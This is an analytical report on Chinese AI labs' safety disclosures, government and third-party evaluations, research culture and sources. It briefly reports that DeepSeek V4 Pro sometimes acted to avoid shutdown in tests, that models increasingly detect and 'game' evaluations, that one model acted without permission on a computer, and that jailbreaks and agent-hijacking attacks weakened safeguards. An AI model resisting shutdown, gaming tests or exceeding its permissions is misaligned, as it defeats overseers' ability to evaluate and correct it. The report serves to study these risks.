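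Alibaba has had a technology ethics committee since September 2022, when its chief technology officer, Cheng Li, led it. The committee predates Qwen, and committees of this kind also deal with matters like privacy and fair algorithms. Its existence doesn't show how many people at Alibaba test models for dangerous capabilities.

Published headcounts would also need careful reading, because a company can count content reviewers, security engineers who protect its servers and researchers who study deception as "safety staff". The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index asked companies about their safety teams in a survey, which let each company choose its own definition. Author lists are more reliable evidence that someone did the work, but they miss employees who never publish. They also don't show how much time each person spends on safety, and the researchers listed on the Qwen3Guard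 paper may spend most of theirs on other parts of Qwen.

### Why the companies publish so little

A shortage of staff is the simplest explanation, especially for the start-ups. Testing for biological risk requires specialists and takes researchers' time away from improving the next model. But a staff shortage can't explain the record of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which spend billions of dollars on AI and could afford a few dozen safety researchers.

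State demands explain more, because a company that fails the content tests can't get its chatbot through the filing process, while one that never checks whether its model can help make a pathogen faces no comparable obstacle. Managers will naturally pay first for the work that lets them launch. The research Alibaba has published also fits this explanation, since a filter like Qwen3Guard helps meet the content rules.

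Some developers may also think the worst dangers are far off. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. The danger he described for the next 10 to 20 years was mass unemployment, and he said technology companies should act as "defenders". One speech is weak evidence of a company's views, and by late 2026 DeepSeek's policy and Moonshot's filtering showed that both companies considered at least some of the other dangers close enough to act on.

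There is direct evidence that companies leave some work unpublished. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but not released the results. Experts attributed this to official caution about public discussion of AI risks. State bodies can also be reticent. CAICT named the companies in its July 2025 tests but has anonymised most of its findings, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

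State demands and secrecy together best explain the record. The content rules gave companies a reason to put content safety first, and official caution discouraged them from discussing their other safety work. But this doesn't justify assuming that a company with no published research has a large hidden programme. DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation could have been a thorough study or a few days of testing, and outsiders can't check it or learn from it either way.

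Officials may also be growing less wary of companies publishing safety work. DeepSeek paid for a public assessment of its model in November and published its risk policy a week later, apparently without objection from the authorities. If publishing such work no longer causes trouble with officials, companies that still publish nothing will find it harder to blame the state.

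## What Chinese developers disclose about their models, and what outside tests find

DeepSeek's new policy promises model cards that cover risk. Until now, Chinese developers have mostly published technical reports written for other engineers. These reports explain how a model works in far more detail than American companies usually offer, but they tend to leave out safety. Readers usually need outside tests to learn how a Chinese model behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

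### Technical reports and system cards

A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs. A system card, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models, concentrates on dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and safeguards. The table compares four Chinese technical reports with one American system card, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6. The reports are DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) and Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3. The Anthropic card and the Moonshot and Zhipu reports all came out in February 2026.

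| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 (largest) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 744 billion (40 billion) | 235 billion (22 billion) | Not disclosed |
| Training data | 33 trillion tokens, broad categories | About 15 trillion tokens on top of Kimi K2's | 28.5 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages | Broad categories, no total |
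| Computing used | Detailed settings, no total | Type of chip, no total | No total | No total | No total |
| Safety tests | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | Weapons, hacking, sabotage, misuse |
| Known dangers | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | No dedicated section | Sometimes acts without permission when using a computer |

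The table supports the common claim that Chinese developers reveal more about method and less about safety. Their openness about method is less impressive than it looks, though, because a developer that publishes a model's weights reveals little more by describing its architecture. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and layers. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and 896 experts, 16 of which process each token, but a competent engineer could have found most of that in the files.

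Openness about method means more when it covers things the weights don't show. DeepSeek's report does well here. While training V4, the company ran into loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a long run. It traced them to extreme values in the expert networks and published two fixes:

- When a spike occurs, the software returns to an earlier point and lets a slightly older copy of the parameters choose the experts for each piece of text. This makes training about 20 percent slower while it is switched on.
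- The software caps some of the values inside each expert, so that none can grow out of control.

DeepSeek said it didn't fully understand why the fixes worked and was publishing them so that others could investigate. American developers rarely share this kind of detail about their best models.

The Chinese reports are much vaguer about data and computing. DeepSeek lists web pages, code and scientific papers among its sources, but doesn't say which websites or books it used. In 2024 it reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, but the training settings in the V4 report include no such figure. By the usual rule of thumb, V4 Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and later training stages could push the total over it, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for the exact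 number.

The second half of the claim holds up better, with some exceptions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that Zhipu had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent. Moonshot, however, published results from simulated attacks on Kimi K2 in 2025 and hacking scores for K3.1 Pro in 2026. A report without a safety section doesn't prove that the developer skipped testing, because Chinese rules require content tests before a public launch and companies don't normally publish the results.

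### What peer review added to the R1 paper

DeepSeek's fullest account of safety in a scientific paper resulted from peer review. The company posted a preprint about R1 when it released the model in January 2025, then submitted a version to *Nature* in February. Eight experts reviewed it, and the journal published it on 17 September. *Nature* described R1 as the first major language model to undergo peer review.

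The reviewers pressed DeepSeek about its training data and whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the web pages used to train the base model could contain text written by other AI systems. The final paper also disclosed that R1's additional training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

The preprint contained very little about safety. During review, DeepSeek added results on publicly available safety benchmarks, a multilingual test of its own, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's server filters switched on. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such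 plans more practical.

That is a frank admission, and the reviewers deserve some credit for it. But the weights had been public for eight months by then, so the review couldn't influence the release. The tests also focused more on how often R1 gave harmful answers than on how much those answers would help an attacker. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have adopted the practice in its ordinary reports, since V4's has no comparable section.

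### Alibaba's safety claims for Qwen4-Max

Stan reports that when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, it said it had kept training data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills. Alibaba also said it had added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Alibaba published scores for programming and costs for office tasks, but there appear to be no published results for either safety measure. Results matter more for the first measure, removing examples of finished attacks. Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, so a model might still be able to do most of the work of an attack without those examples. Moonshot did publish test results for its own filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

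Because Qwen4-Max is closed, an outside tester who gets a refusal can't easily tell whether it came from the filtered training data, the safety training or a filter on Alibaba's servers.

The launch came after Cohere, a Canadian competitor, claimed in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

### Tests by the American and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier, based on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

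CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing. It gave each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, choosing the scores that best fit the results when a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the scale CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

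DeepSeek's own benchmark scores suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, then only two months old. CAISI also found the two models almost level on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, where V4 scored 90 percent and Opus 91. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 60.

Developers choose which results to publish, and questions from public tests can end up in training data, so some gap between their results and those of outside tests is normal. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. In its own report, DeepSeek claimed less than its scores suggested, putting V4 three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, so its estimate and CAISI's differ by only a few months.

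Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a smaller gap in hacking. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. Clark (2026) quotes these results in *Import AI 465* and adds that the gap was somewhat longer for multi-step attacks.

In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests:

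- **ExploitBench** uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a faulty version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target, while the best US models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two strongest US models.

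K3's single complete attack is the most worrying result, because it means a model anyone can download is able to break into a small, poorly protected network on its own once it has initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to completing the attack. The institutes also estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than the others.

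K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 had shown the same weakness in CAISI's own evaluation. It refused most of the 30 obviously malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for similar work without stating a bad motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were good. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on an agent running on the model, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software tailored attacks to GLM-5.2, the model held out longer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but not as long as US closed models.

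### Concordia AI's tests

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that compares frontier models' risks using benchmarks and simulated attacks. In a separate assessment for DeepSeek, it compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

V4 Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas. If DeepSeek's evaluators agreed, the model would fall into the policy's lowest tier and need no special approval for open release. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human experts on some tests and could help with laboratory troubleshooting.

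V4 Pro's safeguards were weak against jailbreaks that adapted to its answers. These attacks cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Extra filters recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the filters on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open models.

Concordia AI also found that the model sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, and its published summary includes no reply from DeepSeek.

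Results like that last one are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that notices may behave better than usual, or treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse. Concordia AI says V4 Pro often noticed it was being tested in two standard evaluations, including the one for shutdown, and urges caution about the results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as US models.

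Test results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. In an independent audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that rates of misaligned behaviour and persuasion changed several-fold between two configurations. Some of the refusals it recorded came from the hosting company's filters, so they are weak evidence of how K3 itself behaves.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The grades below come from two of the index's 2025 editions. The institute published a newer edition in summer 2026.

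| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

A low grade can mean that a company doesn't do the work or that it doesn't publish it. The grades for safety frameworks and information sharing depend almost entirely on documents. The grade for current harms depends partly on how models perform in tests, which publishing more documents wouldn't change. In the other areas it is hard to tell which is the case, because a company that tests for biological risk without disclosing it looks the same to graders as one that doesn't test.

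DeepSeek's grade probably reflects both missing documents and weak safeguards. The company reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks but did not publish it. Its new policy should raise its marks for frameworks even if its models don't change. But Concordia AI's jailbreak results come from the model itself and show a weakness in its safeguards. DeepSeek's rise from F to D within five months is weak evidence of better practice, since the *Nature* paper with its new safety material came out between the two editions.

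Zhipu's case is different because it publicly promised in Seoul to publish a framework, so its failure to publish one is also a broken commitment.

Some critics object that the index rewards Western-style paperwork. The institute acknowledged part of this in July 2025, noting that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates AI by law. The objection has some merit, because a Chinese company gets little credit for content tests it must pass but doesn't publish. But it can't fully explain the Chinese companies' grades, because Meta and xAI had both published safety frameworks by December 2025 and their grades were no better than DeepSeek's or Zhipu's.

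### Can a rival government test fairly?

CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts chip sales to China and put Zhipu on the Entity List. American politicians and analysts use its findings to argue for tougher policies. An article on the legal site Just Security cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models and calls for direct US action to "degrade China's AI developers". When the Chinese journal 文化纵横 (2026) published a translation of an American think-tank report on the dangers of Chinese AI, its editors told readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that such "threats" served to justify suppressing China.

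CAISI's motives are a good reason to check its methods, and one of its comparisons looks unfair. For its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, while the American models kept theirs. CAISI sensibly reasons that a company that downloads a Chinese model gets no filters with it, but the tests therefore compare open models with closed ones as much as Chinese models with American ones. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would help separate the effect of openness from that of country.

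Scores on CAISI's private benchmarks are more trustworthy because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, but DeepSeek and Zhipu can't check whether the questions or the grading were fair. ExploitBench is public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat that part of CAISI's testing.

Evidence from outside the US government supports the main findings. Britain's institute found Chinese models months behind in hacking, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that DeepSeek paid, found lower capabilities and safeguards that jailbreaks could badly weaken. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. For example, it found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

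The bigger risk of bias lies in how politicians use the tests. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The warning is fair, because CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words made R1 write less secure code. But if officials discount every good result because a hidden flaw might remain, no test could clear a Chinese model. American models can have hidden flaws too, and outsiders can't download the weights of most of the leading ones to look for them.

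## Research and working culture compared with Western labs

The people who build China's frontier models have less work experience on average than their American counterparts, and many are still students. This is the best-documented difference between the two countries' labs. Evidence on hours, hierarchy and beliefs is much thinner, and comes mostly from a few interviews with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and from a group of foreign writers who toured Chinese labs for nine days in spring 2026.

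### Who gets hired

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares technical vacancies at six Chinese developers with those at leading US labs. The Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at the US labs. The Chinese average counts graduate vacancies as requiring no experience. It rises to 3.4 years among adverts that state a number, so nearly half of the gap depends on how the other adverts are counted. The Chinese government also urges universities to find graduates jobs through campus recruitment, while an American employer that reserves jobs for recent graduates risks breaking discrimination law.

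Interns do much of the core research at Chinese AI labs. Kevin Xu, who was on the spring tour, writes in his newsletter Interconnected (2026) that internships last one or two years and that interns get the same access to data and chips as full-time staff. Most are doctoral students whose universities don't have enough chips for ambitious experiments, so their supervisors let them work at companies that allow them to publish the results. Nathan Lambert, who was on the same tour, found students among the core contributors at every Chinese lab he visited. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships. Both companies do run paid programmes for newcomers.

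The two countries also differ on publication. A Chinese student can expect a joint paper from an internship. By contrast, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers for competitive reasons.

Liang has defended hiring beginners since DeepSeek was founded. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said experienced people suited short-term goals, but experience mattered less in the long run. In a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he described his staff as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. He also said nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas.

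### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked the second claim by tracing where the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers had studied or worked. Just over half of those with usable records had never had an affiliation outside China. About a quarter had ties to the United States, and 63 percent of that group had spent only a year there.

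A June 2026 extension of the study covered seven papers and 356 authors. According to the Hoover Institution (2026) summary, 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The other 85 have no known affiliation, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on how many of those 85 also spent their careers in China.

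The 31 people who worked on all seven papers have more international backgrounds, and only ten of them had wholly Chinese careers on record. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's description of an all-local team unless many of the others had been abroad only briefly.

The study is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home, but much weaker evidence about whether talent is leaving the United States. Most of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, which is unsurprising because the sample included only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers and so excluded anyone who stayed at Google. The Carnegie Endowment avoided this problem by following 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

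Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's core team was not inexperienced. But the median count for all authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers. Those citations are weak evidence of how experienced the researchers were when they started.

### Does DeepSeek still work the way Liang described?

In 2024 Liang said that any employee could use the training cluster without approval, and that people chose their own work and formed teams across the company. His example was multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of saving memory. It began when a young researcher studied how earlier attention designs had developed and thought of an alternative. The company then formed a team, which spent months making it work. Staff could therefore try ideas freely, but a large project needed management's support.

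Liang described a similar system to investors in May 2026. A transcript of the talk leaked in July, and 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that DeepSeek's institutional investors confirmed the transcript was genuine. 虎嗅 warns that software produced the text, so names and figures may be wrong. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had no performance targets and tried to keep formal projects to less than half of employees' time. Many Chinese articles repeat these details, but their only source is one talk by a founder who was raising money.

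DeepSeek changed a lot between May and October 2026:

- In May it hired Cui Tianyi, a former engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, to build software that turns its models into agents, as Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, reported.
- In June it said it wanted to at least double the size of every department, according to Hale (2026), in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*.
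- In September Cui advertised about 150 jobs on his team.
- In October the company merged that team with its web, app and platform teams into a product department and began looking for senior product managers.

Liang had told investors to expect some of this, saying that parts of the company would get a stricter hierarchy as it grew, while research would stay loosely organised. In November, *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) still described a research group with roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else. The research culture has therefore probably survived, but it no longer extends to the whole company. It is unclear whether staff can still use the cluster without approval. The published accounts of Liang's 2026 talk don't repeat that promise, and he stressed in the talk how short of computing power DeepSeek was.

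Poaching did less damage to DeepSeek than the headlines suggested. 冯 names four prominent researchers who left between November 2025 and April 2026, but reports few departures since the first funding round. The company now has an outside valuation, so its options are worth something. At the autumn price, a 0.01 percent stake would be worth about 60 million yuan ($9 million) before tax and the cost of exercising the options. Registry records don't yet show a separate entity for employees' shares, so outsiders can't tell how large a stake employees will get.

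Former DeepSeek researchers have almost never founded start-ups, unlike those who leave other Chinese companies. 冯 suggests that because DeepSeek has so few managers, few people leave with titles that attract investors. At the big platforms, some senior employees quietly ask venture funds how much they might raise, and resign only if the amount is high enough.

### How Chinese companies differ from each other

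Zhang Chi worked on mathematics at ByteDance's Seed division in 2025 and 2026. In *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* (Into Asia), he says that team leaders were responsible for their models' scores on particular benchmarks, and that a poor score could hurt an employee's evaluation. The fastest chips went to the teams that trained the main models, while his team used Nvidia's weaker H20. After his team reached silver-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it took on more responsibility for the main model's maths performance. Zhang found this dull and left for Peking University, where he could choose his own research.

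| | DeepSeek | ByteDance's Seed | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Founder-controlled start-up | Division of a large platform | Listed university spin-off |
| Research structure | About two levels | Separate teams for each stage of training | Model teams, plus a unit for exploratory research |
| How it judges researchers | No formal targets, according to its founder | Benchmarks and performance reviews | Not publicly documented |
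| Price of staff shares | Set in private funding rounds | Set by the company's own scheme | Set daily on the stock exchange |
| Main evidence | The founder's interviews and a leaked talk | One former researcher and one manager | Job adverts and short visits |

On this evidence, DeepSeek and Seed differ from each other more than Seed differs from a large American lab. Zhang once interned at Google, and when he compares the two companies he mentions Google's better software and larger supply of chips but not a different style of management. However, his account covers only one team, and he says the main training teams were under much more pressure.

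Qwen's researchers have faced pressure from customers as well. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical leader, said that meeting delivery demands used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to next-generation research. He left Alibaba during its 2026 reorganisations and founded a start-up in Shanghai.

Several Chinese labs told Xu that, despite chip shortages, they use half or more of their computing for experiments because they can't risk many failed training runs. Epoch AI estimated that experiments also took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so these labs and OpenAI differ much more in how many chips they have than in how they divide them.

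### Hours and pay

China's technology industry is known for "996", working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, which China's top court declared illegal in 2021. Zhang's team at ByteDance arrived between 10:30 and 11 a.m. and left at about 9:30 p.m. They worked for about eight of those hours, because they took a two-hour midday break, when many people slept, and up to an hour and a half for dinner. Liang says DeepSeek's staff rarely work overtime because research needs a relaxed atmosphere. Feng adds a practical reason, that tired people make bad decisions and waste computing power.

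Other Chinese labs work their staff harder. Xu met one researcher who had a fever but still hosted the visitors for two days, and others who were working through a national holiday.

American labs can be just as demanding. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. Wired reported that summer that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week. Nobody has published a survey comparing the two countries' labs, so the popular belief that Chinese researchers work longer hours is unproven.

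The highest American offers are much larger than the highest Chinese ones. ByteDance reportedly gave Guo Daya, who had worked on DeepSeek's R1, a package worth just under $15 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These are extreme cases and say little about ordinary salaries in either country.

### What they believe about general AI

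Liang said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take two, five or ten years, but would arrive "in our lifetimes". In 2026 he told investors that models had already learned to reason at length and were now learning to act as agents. Next they would have to keep learning from experience, as an employee does. A model that could do this might then develop its own successor, and capable robots would come last. According to the outlet Elsewhere, Liang wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful first of all to the company's own developers, because he thinks this is the fastest route to AGI.

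Liang puts self-improvement before robots, which contradicts a common contrast between the United States and China. Afra Wang writes in *Mandate of AI* that Silicon Valley imagines software improving itself, while Chinese thinking favours intelligence that works in the physical world. That may describe Chinese government plans and robotics companies, but it doesn't describe Liang's priorities.

Other Chinese researchers are more doubtful. Zhang doesn't believe that training on ever more data will be enough to produce general AI. He thinks the American lead is growing. He guessed that the heads of listed companies such as Zhipu would disagree, but Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had said at the January conference that the gap might be widening.

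Leaders of Chinese AI labs say much less in public about the dangers of general AI than their Western counterparts. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war. 虎嗅's summary of Liang's almost four-hour talk to investors covers vision, technology, business, competition and management but has no section on safety. DeepSeek published its risk policy seven months after the talk, so the priorities Liang presented there were a poor guide to what the company was working on.

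Several younger researchers told Xu that general AI will exist when it can replace them. They seemed more curious than worried. When visitors asked about safety, the researchers agreed that it mattered but considered it the government's job.

### Why public dissent is rare

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A month later 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for the right to warn the public about AI risks. No current or former employee of a Chinese frontier developer is known to have made a similar public protest.

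The law discourages such protests but doesn't fully explain their absence. No Chinese law specifically forbids a researcher from calling a model dangerous. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent Tsinghua scientists, signed an international call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. But a young engineer has less protection than a famous professor. Officials can invoke broad secrecy rules and an unwritten understanding that the state decides what AI is for, and they can restrict travel. Since January 2026, by contrast, California has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

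Employment contracts probably matter less. Chinese employers can stop senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years, which California doesn't allow, but this restricts where people work next, not what they say. Contracts have also restricted speech in the US. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company.

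Wang and Xu think researchers stay out of these debates because they have no way to influence them. Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence to humility, then corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. All three writers were on the same tour, so their agreement that researchers stay out of the debates is weaker evidence than if they had visited separately. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the visitors met only a few people at each company. Researchers who feared the technology would also have had good reason not to say so to a group of foreign writers.

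At least one reader, who claimed to work at one of the labs, disagreed in an anonymous reply to Interconnects, saying that rivalry between the labs was real and that an engineering mindset and "power" often drowned out social and moral questions. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the reply.

Chinese technology workers have complained in public about other things, usually anonymously. In 2019 they used GitHub to organise a campaign against 996 and list companies that practised it. In July 2025, during the dispute over whether Huawei had copied Qwen, someone who claimed to work in Huawei's AI laboratory posted a long account on GitHub accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own.

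Fear alone therefore can't explain why there are no similar protests about safety. A more likely reason is that few people in Chinese companies seem to work full time on catastrophic risks, although the companies don't publish reliable figures. Leike's job was to work on such risks, and he could expect journalists and politicians to listen when he resigned. A Chinese researcher with the same worries would have fewer colleagues who shared them and little chance of changing policy by going public.

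## How outsiders learn about these companies and where they go wrong

Outsiders know more about these companies' finances than about their culture or safety work, because securities law and company registration require them to disclose some financial information. Much of the rest reaches English readers indirectly, and errors can enter at every step. For example, an employee talks to a reporter, a Chinese website summarises the story, and a translator or an AI tool turns the summary back into English.

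### What each source can establish

The table puts first the sources whose authors risk a penalty for lying or whose statements outsiders can test.

| Rank | Source | What it can establish | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock exchange filings | Revenue, losses, large shareholdings | Companies choose flattering measures, and unlisted developers file nothing |
| 2 | Company registry records | Who owns what percentage, and since when | They give nominal capital, not the price investors paid |
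| 3 | Technical reports, code and weights | How a model works | Developers pick the benchmarks and leave out data sources |
| 4 | Official rules | What the law requires | Vague wording, and little about enforcement |
| 5 | Chinese outlets with their own reporters, such as Caixin and LatePost | Deals and staff changes inside companies | Censorship, lawsuits and owners' interests |
| 6 | Anonymous sources in Reuters, Bloomberg or The Information | Plans that nobody has announced | Sources' motives, and terms that change before a deal closes |
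| 7 | Translation projects, such as CSET's and ChinaTalk's | The wording of a Chinese text | Translators choose texts that will interest foreigners |
| 8 | Social media | A first hint | Anonymity and invention |

The best source depends on the question. Official rules are the only conclusive evidence of what the law requires. Registry records are a poor guide to a company's size. 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's main legal entity had 46 employees with social insurance in 2025, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 150 employees. A company can employ people through several entities, so the registry figure is only a minimum.

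Censorship distorts Chinese coverage mostly by omission. Chinese reporters can cover a funding round in great detail, but reporting on a fallen politician's business connections is much riskier, and the news that StepFun had halted its listing came from Reuters, a foreign agency. In 2021 the CAC dropped Caixin from its list of outlets whose news other websites may republish, which made Caixin's investigations harder to find.

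Lawsuits discourage false stories and some true ones. China's Civil Code protects companies' reputations and can make a publisher liable for repeating a serious falsehood without making reasonable checks. A small outlet with one frightened source may decide that an accurate story isn't worth the risk.

Commercial interests are easier to trace. Alibaba bought about 30 percent of Yicai's parent company in 2015 and the *South China Morning Post* in 2016, so praise for Alibaba's Qwen models in either outlet is worth checking against a second source. Tianyancha, an app that sells access to registry data, also writes up company records as news. DoNews republished one such item, *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026), with a notice that it didn't vouch for the content. Western analysts have commercial interests too. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells its detailed chip estimates.

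### What DeepSeek V3 cost

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 model covers only the final training run, though many people still believe it was the cost of building the model. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips: 2.664 million for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

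DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are plausible. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion a second, a third of its top 16-bit speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to estimate about 2.5 million hours, within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower hourly price. Unlike the hours, which describe what DeepSeek did, the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price.

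DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and never presented it as its total spending. Interconnects first called the cited numbers "not yet true" in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, then added a correction saying that the problem was the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion itself.

Those experiments can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, explains why it gives training time instead of a single dollar figure. For one late stage, the developers ran four versions side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to find the best setting. A cost figure based only on the main run leaves out such work.

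SemiAnalysis's report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. It put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These outside estimates cover chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and used for trading, research and answering users as well as training, so they are no better than the $5.6 million figure as a measure of what V3 cost. V3's full cost, including the failed experiments, was certainly higher than $5.6 million, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows by how much.

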